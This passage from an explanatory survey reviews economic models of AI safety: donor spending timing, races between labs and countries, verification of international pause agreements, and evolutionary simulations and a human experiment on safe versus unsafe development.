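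Gans's argument is stronger when people can easily stop using the technology after a bad result. It applies well to harms that first appear as small, correctable incidents, such as faulty medical advice. Learning from use helps little if the first clear sign of danger is an irreversible loss of control.

### When philanthropists should spend

Donors who fund AI safety work face their own timing problem. Money that they invest can pay for more research later, but only if it arrives before AGI does. A 2022 optimisation, which is separate from the question of how much compute a lab gives to safety, treats all such donors as a single funder. The funder chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. With the modellers' best guesses for the main settings, the equations are

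dM/dt = gM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

M is the funder's money, which grows at a rate g. R is the stock of research, and x is spending on research. I is the stock of influence, and y is spending on influence. Returns diminish quickly, so doubling research spending produces only 23 percent more new research. Influence loses half its value in under three years unless the funder renews it. It also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, and the model represents this with a falling factor c.

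Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is for AGI. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle of the range. The funder maximises

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where Q(t) is the probability of success if AGI arrives at time t, p(t) is the funder's forecast for that date, and d is a discount rate of 2 percent a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The best average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a rough share of the funder's capital each year, is as follows.

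| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The modellers estimated that actual spending was 3 percent or less and concluded that donors should spend more. The effect of difficulty depends on the timeline. If AGI is near and the problem is hard, the funder has to spend quickly because saved money would come too late. If AGI is distant and the problem is hard, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve. A higher discount rate also favours spending now. One reader considers a rate of 2 percent far too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI, and a lower rate would weaken the case for spending now.

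To account for uncertainty, the modellers drew nearly all the settings at random from plausible ranges, which lowered the best constant spending rate to 4 to 6 percent a year. The best rate rises with the funder's wealth, because a richer funder can reach the steep part of the S-curve sooner. More than half of the $32 billion that the modellers counted as available to the wider effective altruism movement was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

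One reader, who had built a different model, argued that a donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, which makes the problem a game and can change the answer. The modellers replied that most funders of AI safety share a goal, so treating them as one is reasonable. The same reader found an error that made the value of spending after a warning of imminent AGI depend on the currency unit. The main results assume no such spending, so this error doesn't affect them, but the reader considered the quantitative conclusions unreliable.

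Another reader suspected that donors had already funded every project that looked worthwhile, and that much higher spending might do harm by making the movement look wasteful. The model does not allow for this, because it assumes that more money always buys at least a little more research or influence. It also leaves out research funded by anyone else, which the modellers expected to be its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far off. If labs and governments will do most of the safety research, the timing of donations matters much less.

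## Models of competition between labs and between countries

Rival labs and governments don't share a goal, so a modeller has to work out how each will respond to the others, whereas donors who share a goal may reasonably be treated as one funder. One method starts with a guess at every lab's plan, finds each lab's best plan if the others kept to the guess, and repeats this step with the new plans until they stop changing. The resulting plans are an equilibrium.

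Much of this literature follows *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.3, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with any level below 0.2, and it would rather take that gamble than lose. The leader is secure only at 0.3, where the follower can't win even without precautions, and the probability of disaster is then 70 percent. With a lead of 0.1, it would be 90 percent, so closer races are more dangerous. In the model, adding teams or giving them better information about everyone's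 capabilities can also make a disaster more likely.

### Why racing labs outpace a common rule

Gan puts three labs into the takeoff model described earlier. With safety research held at 5 percent of compute, each lab chooses the constant research share that maximises

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ).

H is the cumulative hazard from all three labs, so the first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. T is the lab's finishing date, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. B is the lab's value regardless of who leads the market, Π is a commercial prize worth three times B, and p is the lab's chance of winning that prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win 55 percent of the time.

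The labs race because each controls only a third of the hazard. When all three put 50 percent of compute into research, one more month of delay by all of them would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, because the additional safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. But a lab that delays alone lowers only its own third of the hazard, which protects just 2.75 percent of its expected payoff. It loses the same amount by delaying, 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize, so no lab wants to change its timing.

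Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so each benefits from the full fall in hazard and none loses ground to the others. They keep slowing down until another month of delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 percent.

The table also shows what happens if only one of the two forces is present. The forces are the contest, as Gan calls it, and the hazard externality, meaning that a lab ignores the harm its research does to the other labs' chances of survival. The 37 months comes from his growth equation, and he reports the other figures.

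| Situation | Fall in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If the externality is removed first, that eliminates 42 points, and removing the contest eliminates the remaining 27, or 39 percent. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm it does needs three times as much hazard reduction before it gives up any advantage,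 including a better chance at the prize.

If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, commercial rivalry accounts for 69 percent of the extra risk when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the externality is the larger cause. Rivalry therefore explains over 90 percent of the extra risk only under one order of removal and when the risk at full speed is high.

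Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit the assumed 50 percent research share rather than measuring it. At that share, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the externality can explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest accounts for the rest by construction. The calculation shows how much an early lead would have to be worth for such a race to make sense, and testing it would require evidence on how customers reward early leaders. The results are also sensitive to the contest's strength. If the contest is half as strong, labs choose a research share of 8 percent and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it is twice as strong, they choose 95 percent, the most the model allows, and finish in 14.6 months.

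For some inputs, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race. If full speed carries a risk below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the externality alone push labs beyond a 50 percent research share. The survey medians of 5 to 10 percent mentioned earlier are below this threshold, though they aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff. The fit also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because the same danger is concentrated in fewer months and finishing quickly avoids more exposure.

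The 69-month figure depends on what the model assumes the labs care about. Their payoff excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff period, so nearly stopping research for more than five years lowers it only slightly. It also excludes harm to everyone outside the labs, and counting that harm would favor even more caution. The common rule is therefore best for the modelled labs but not necessarily for society. If the rule may delay completion by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent.

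### Rules that leave the race in place

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, includes no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, these four commitments can't slow the race, even if they become law, because a month's head start is still worth as much to each lab as before.

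Audits might still lead labs to do more safety research. Gan represents this by raising every lab's safety share.

| Safety share | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under a common research rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the model, labs race faster when safety improves, because a month of delay then removes less hazard. They also race faster if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If labs kept the same speed, this would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 percent, but they raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

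With a 25 percent safety share, the racing labs leave no compute for customers, which they can do only because the model gives service revenue no value. A real lab needs customers to help pay for its chips and would probably use less than 75 percent of its compute for research, so a high safety share might reduce risk by more than the table shows. The comparison between 53.6 and 4.1 percent is also a poor measure of the effect of safety research itself. Once a common rule limits speed, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk by less than two points.

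Restraint by one lab reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. Most of the reduction comes from the slow lab's own third of the hazard, since the risk would have fallen to 61 percent even if its rivals hadn't slowed. Cutting one lab's research to 5 or 10 percent also achieves less than a third of what a common rule would.

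When one lab holds back, its rivals' odds of getting the prize improve. They slow down if the prize is very large, because the better odds already give them a lot to lose and extra speed adds proportionally less. With a smaller prize, they speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two responses for small changes, so the direction of the response isn't a robust result.

A voluntary agreement by all the labs to slow down would be unstable, because each could gain by secretly speeding up. Competition law may be an obstacle too. American guidance on joint research and standards weighs their benefits against their harms. Gan suggests regulators could treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but his model has no prices, so it can't show that such an exemption would be harmless.

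Gan finds that the race would disappear, without any limit on research shares, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's frontier, so each lab would bear the full hazard its work adds. Average research would fall to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

This result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. A six-month delay would give the discoverer a six-month lead, and keeping research private would restore the incentive to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings. Publishing safety research or reporting compute shares, as some pacing proposals require, wouldn't have the same effect, because labs could still keep their capability advances private.

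### More competitors

In Gan's model, a lab in a two-way race accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 5 percent of the hazard. The threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three labs and 10.6 percent with four. Across the same three cases, the research share rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent. Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at a given research share, so adding a lab changes only incentives. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, the incentive to race can weaken beyond three labs, though total risk still rises in every case he calculated.

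In Gan's model, each new lab has its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine, among other cases, an industry with a fixed pool of resources. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

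That behaviour can be rational because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of one is 30 percent if a particular firm stays out of the race. That firm's expected payoff from staying out is −30. If it joins, the risk rises to 32 percent, but it gets a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 40 if everyone survives, so its expected payoff is about −25. The firm is therefore better off joining, even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

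UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, suggests that this helps explain why AI executives warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them. The researchers also find that a firm that can credibly commit to caution can lead its rivals to slow down, and that a cautious government project could have a similar effect. Gan's model offers weaker support for such commitments, because the rival firms in it slow down only partly and sometimes not at all.

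Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies using a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes gives bad advice, and the firm that deployed it is fined or loses reputation. Safety training reduces these accidents. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

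The provider's safety work benefits every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the access fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. It invests more when it charges a subscription instead of charging per unit of use. A minimum safety standard doesn't reduce anyone's investment and can raise it, although a very strict one could make firms stop using the AI or drive the provider out of the market.

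Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which explains much of the contrast with the racing models. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the firm responsible loses customers to its competitors. In a catastrophe, the careful firm loses as much as the careless one. Competition therefore rewards safety in Tsoy's market but penalises it in Gan's. Tsoy judges whether firms "overinvest" by their profits, or by a measure of welfare that leaves out accidents' direct harm to consumers, so the finding doesn't mean that society would want less safety.

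### When limiting compute makes AI safer

Labs use compute for both capability and safety, so a limit on it can reduce either. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this through the price of compute. In their model, a lab's performance p and safety s are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the compute it buys for each purpose. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes stronger. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The number s is the odds that the lab causes no disaster, so s = 4 means a 4-to-1 chance, or 80 percent.

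For identical labs, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both one half and a higher price makes a lab cut its compute for both safety and performance to a quarter of what it was, performance halves. If θ is 2, the weaker system is so much easier to control that the odds of avoiding disaster double from 4-to-1 to 8-to-1, which raises the probability from 80 to 89 percent. If θ is one half, the loss of safety research outweighs the gain in control, and the probability falls from 80 to 74 percent.

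A moderate compute subsidy for a single lab can increase danger by intensifying the race. A very large one can make the probability of disaster as low as the funder likes, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend freely on safety. The result for very large subsidies assumes a prize of fixed size. A lab that valued better performance for its own sake might keep pushing ahead even without competitors.

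Subsidising the most careful lab isn't always best. If one lab considers a disaster worse than its rival does, giving it cheap compute can lead the less careful rival to cut corners to keep up. Giving the cheap compute to the less careful lab instead may relieve that pressure, while the careful lab stays cautious. But if a lab thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping its rival is safer. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of inputs but did not prove them, so exceptions could exist between the combinations they tested.

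Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of resources on risk depends instead on the number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. UChicago Harris reports that when there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because developers have room to spend on both safety and capability. Above that number, more resources increase the danger. A government that restricts compute without reducing the number of firms might therefore help, while one that has already consolidated the industry might do better to support the remaining firms.

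Gan's racing model can't settle whether limiting total compute is beneficial, because safety research in the model doesn't speed up with total compute. A limit would therefore slow capability research without slowing safety research. This assumption favors limits, but it excludes the slowdown in safety research that produces Jensen and colleagues' results. Measuring how compute affects the pace of safety research would do more to resolve the disagreement than refining the model of the race.

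### A country that slows down alone

A common rule for domestic labs doesn't bind foreign ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a following country that starts six months behind and races at full speed. Its capability rises through its own research and through the diffusion of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

If the leader stops, its six-month lead takes longer than six months to close because the follower has less and less left to copy. Suppose that diffusion initially supplies four fifths of the follower's progress and, for simplicity, that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. The follower then catches up in about 12 months, twice the original lead. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgments of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, and infers that diffusion initially supplies 81 percent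 of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured that share. With a lead of four or eight months and the same catch-up time, the simplified calculation would give 94 or 58 percent.

The domestic rule that stretched the takeoff period to 69 months fails in this setting because, with research at 0.06 percent of compute, the follower overtakes the leader after about 13.6 months. The leader must devote at least 0.85 percent of compute to research to stay ahead until it finishes. At that share, the global risk is still 72 percent, most of it from the follower.

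The table compares several policies for the leader while the follower races. In one column, the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other country's. In the other column, the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too.

| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
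| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors: 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research-model lag | 87% | 97% |

Without a foreign rival, the ceiling and the lag reduce the leader's own risk to 65 and 68 percent respectively, but with a rival they raise the global risk. Both impose delays late, which gives the follower time to catch up and run its own, less safe systems at the most dangerous stage. If the rival keeps racing, this is an argument against late delay, though the result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

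Global risk depends more on whether the first arrival ends the danger than on which policy is chosen. A pause looks excellent if it does, but achieves little if both countries must finish. Sharing safety research could help in the second case. With floors that leave 7.7 percent for capability research, global risk falls from 90 to 35 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

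The leader can also try to slow the follower. Halving diffusion, for example through better security against theft, extends the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents chip restrictions, extends it to 13.3 months. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the global risk falls from 29 percent to 18 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second, provided that the first arrival ends the danger. Gan doesn't include the cost of either measure or ask whether a government could achieve it.

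### Why an agreement may expire

Two countries that pause together avoid being overtaken, but each may cheat. Gan represents their choice as a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly and successfully gets 3.2, and the country it leaves behind gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race.

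Monitoring can change the outcome if a country that detects cheating has time to restart. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month and the other country has w months to respond. The cheater escapes detection for that long with probability e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring also costs each country 27m. A country gains only 1.5 from a joint pause, so it will pay for at most 0.0556 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a shortest workable response time of 6.89 months.

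Gan's main result is that the response time shrinks while both countries comply. The capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
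| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It lasts only 10.9 months if either the countries need two months to restart development or compute doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, close enough to the end of the planned 36-month pause that a cheater would no longer have time to catch up. Doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

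The countries could also agree to match each other's safety research. This would make a joint pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so they would pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. In Gan's illustration, the agreement then lasts 25.5 months. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety work, but matching would still prolong the agreement if this raised monitoring costs by less than 27 percent.

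These dates are relevant to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any of the periods above. But the dates don't transfer directly, because the capabilities to steal or reproduce would be different. Gan freezes development at the start of the takeoff period, while Plan A would freeze it when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

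More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind the leader but has the same compute catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement can then start at the baseline monitoring cost, though one could if monitoring cost half as much. Between countries with equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if the cheater needs a substantial lead to gain a decisive advantage. If that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts 12.4 months.

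It is uncertain what counts as decisive, even in the main example. A follower that cheats from the first day would overtake the paused leader but then have nothing left to copy. The leader would still finish first if it paused for the full 36 months. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it for military or political advantage before either side finishes.

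At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. The 32 percent chance of discovery is just enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A government that misjudged its rival's payoffs could therefore easily buy too little monitoring, and Gan has no evidence from which to estimate those payoffs. Racing also remains an equilibrium of the game, so good inspections make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it.

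The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 80 percent in the takeoff model. When Gan uses the higher figure, the threat to restart is not credible at first, because a country that discovered cheating would rather fall behind than join such a dangerous race. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing is safe enough for the threat to work, and the agreement holds until month 10.4. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the threat is credible immediately, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries stop paying for inspections almost at once.

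## Agent-based simulations and the experiments that test them

The labs in Gan's racing model work out their best plans, whereas developers in an agent-based model can copy more successful competitors. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a race model of this kind in *To regulate or not*, and later simulations and experiments reuse its rules.

### The evolutionary race model

Two developers compete to complete W development steps. In each round, a developer who follows safety precautions pays a cost c and completes one step, while one who ignores them pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

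During the race, developers also share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. In each round, outsiders may discover an unsafe developer's conduct. That developer then earns nothing from the market that round, and a safe rival takes all of it. An unsafe developer may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is p for a developer that never takes precautions and proportionally lower for one that sometimes does.

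Han and colleagues allow three strategies: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

The following payoffs are averages per round in one of the paper's settings, with s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, a 50 percent chance of discovery and p = 60 percent.

| Strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
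|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Always unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Two safe developers take 100 rounds to finish and split the prize, which gives each of them 50 a round. The market adds 2 a round and safety costs 1, so each earns 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, plus 1.2 from the market. It has a 40 percent chance of keeping these earnings, so it expects 60.5 a round. A developer earns more by being unsafe against either kind of rival, but two unsafe developers earn much less than two safe ones.

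Imitation then determines which strategy spreads through a population of 100 developers. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and copies that developer's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)),

where the difference is how much more the other developer earns, and β sets how strongly earnings matter. With β = 0.1, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73 percent. If both earn the same, the probability is 50 percent. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random, which then either dies out or takes over. The result is the share of time that the population spends with each strategy. In the example, nearly everyone is unsafe most of the time.

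Conditional safety doesn't prevent this when the race is short. A conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind in the first round and then moves as fast as its unsafe rival, so it never catches up and gets no part of the prize.

### When regulation helps and when it costs speed

When the prize is much larger than the income from the market, two formulas describe the outcome. The first compares a world where everyone is safe with one where everyone is unsafe. Safe developers each earn B/2W per round from the prize, and unsafe ones earn (1 − p) × sB/2W. Universal safety is therefore better for developers if

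p > 1 − 1/s.

The second formula shows which strategy spreads more easily. Suppose a developer faces safe and unsafe rivals equally often. A safe developer gets half of the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of the prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and it gets there s times as fast. Safety spreads more easily if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

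With a speed advantage of 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent.

| Probability of disaster | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Holds back useful speed |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises average payoffs |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little, as developers are safe anyway |

More competitors widen the middle zone. The lower boundary stays at 33 percent, but the upper one rises to 88 percent with three developers and 94 percent with five, because there is a greater chance that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

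The payoffs also show when a temporary rule could have a lasting effect. With p at 60 percent, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one however many others are safe, so unsafe development would return once a regulator lifted the rule. With p at 70 percent, safe development continues without the rule if at least 79 percent of developers already practise it, and with p at 90 percent the threshold is 14 percent.

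Han and colleagues reach a different conclusion for very long races, where the prize is too distant to matter and developers compete for the market. In a race of a million steps with a 20 percent probability of disaster and the other settings unchanged, developers earn 1.2 a round if everyone is unsafe and 1.0 if everyone is safe. But each developer earns more by being safe, whichever kind of rival it faces, because outsiders discover unsafe developers half the time and their safe rivals then take the whole market. Developers are therefore more cautious than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

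### How the payoffs create the zones

The recommendation to encourage risk-taking depends on Han and colleagues' narrow measure of social welfare, which is the developers' average payoff. They also test disasters that hurt a safe rival as well as the unsafe developer. The boundaries for short races don't move, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. Neither version includes harm to the public. If outsiders also lost nine times as much as the developer in each disaster, the boundary below which unsafe development is better would drop from 33 percent to about 3 percent.

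The low-risk zone also depends on the value the model assigns to speed. When both developers are unsafe, neither gains on the other, but both finish in two thirds of the time. The model averages payoffs over rounds, so their prize per round is 50 percent larger. If speed affected only who wins, the low-risk zone would disappear, because universal safety would be better at any probability of disaster. Unsafe development would still spread whenever that probability was below 67 percent.

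Some speed probably has social value, since useful systems would arrive earlier. But the model includes no estimate of that value or of the public harm, so it can't support the claim that regulation holds back useful speed.

### Developers on a network

In the original model, any developer can meet and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on a network, where each one races only against its neighbours and copies only them. It leaves out conditional safety, so each simulated developer is either always safe or always unsafe. A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races.

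| Network | Developers | Connections | Unsafe development in short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | Everyone with everyone | Matches the original model |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | Four each | Almost unchanged |
| Scale-free | 1,000 | Four on average, with a few highly connected hubs | Clearly lower |
| Clustered scale-free | 1,000 | As above, but neighbours are often connected to each other | Lower still |

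The results for scale-free networks are averages of 25 simulations on each of ten networks. The comparison with the lattice shows that limiting each developer to a few neighbours doesn't change behaviour unless developers also differ in how many connections they have.

The payoffs in the earlier example suggest why hubs help. An unsafe hub with 30 neighbours earns a lot at first, but its neighbours copy it, and its earnings fall to 30 × 30.6, or 918, once they are all unsafe. When neighbours copy a safe hub of the same size, its earnings rise to 30 × 51, or 1,530. An ordinary unsafe developer with four safe neighbours earns only 242, so it tends to copy the safe hub, which therefore keeps its followers.

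This reduces the need for regulation in the middle zone but doesn't remove it, especially near the lower boundary, where unsafe development still spreads. In very long races, diverse connections instead lead to more risk-taking. This usually benefits developers as a group, although it sometimes continues at levels of risk where safety would be better for them.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers permanently safe, starting with the most connected ones, the hubs. In short races with a 50 percent probability of disaster, making the hubs safe leads many other developers to become safe too, and extending this to less connected developers adds little. In very long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe is usually enough to convert all 1,000 developers, even when they would benefit from going faster. On a complete network, where every developer is connected to every other,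 fixing the behaviour of 10 percent of developers has very little effect on the rest.

The case for regulating a few hubs depends heavily on adding up each developer's payoffs from all its neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide that total by the number of neighbours, most of the benefit of scale-free networks disappears. A safe hub then scores 51, less than the 60.5 of an unsafe developer with safe neighbours. Adding up payoffs makes sense for a company that can win a prize in each of 30 separate markets, but much less sense for a race to a single prize, such as the first system to outperform human experts, which a well-connected company can win only once.

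There are also few frontier labs, and each competes with nearly all of the others, so their network is nearly complete. The simulations find no benefit in complete networks. The results may apply better to the many firms that build products on top of frontier models.

### People playing the race

The simulations assume that developers follow fixed strategies and copy successful ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Participants played competing companies in pairs, and each chose safe or unsafe development in every round.

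Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The company in front at the end won 100 points, but before collecting them it faced a risk of losing everything. That risk was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe. The loser faced no such risk.

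The three treatments differed only in the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The rules imply the following expected payoffs for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction, and the difference between the two treatments was close to zero.

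The experimenters added the treatment with a maximum risk of 10 percent later, after noticing that many participants started unsafe and then responded to their rival. Behaviour in this treatment differed slightly to moderately from behaviour in the other two. The regressions indicate that people were more often unsafe in the 10 percent treatment, as one would expect, but a figure caption in the preprint has the direction reversed. The caption is probably wrong, because the preprint's discussion also describes less unsafe play at high risk.

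The findings in the paper's title came from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han designed after their predictions failed. The clearest result is that people tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. In a regression covering 2,888 choices, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

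Even this result is less certain than it looks. The rival's effect is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. Some pairs may simply have contained two people who were often unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their regressions show associations, not the effect of one choice on the next.

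The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker. In the most detailed regression, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). After a player had been unsafe, a larger lead was associated with higher estimated odds of an unsafe choice. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though the difference was not significant by the usual standard. Unsafe play puts people ahead, so the effects of a player's position and habits are hard to separate.

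Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment can't test that recommendation because every participant faced the same competition. The participants were also members of the public, more than half of them from South Africa or Poland, and they risked only their own earnings.

### Which decision rules fit the data

The experiment gives some support to conditional strategies. Participants responded to their rivals, which the always-safe and always-unsafe developers in Cimpeanu and colleagues' networks can't do. But the original conditional strategy starts safe, and many participants started unsafe, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival.

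An evolutionary model of the experiment includes this strategy and the three original ones. When imitation of success is strong, the always unsafe strategy is the most common at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the new strategy at 60 percent and conditional safety at 90 percent. This version of the model predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98 percent to about 2 percent between the 60 and 90 percent treatments, but participants' behaviour hardly changed.

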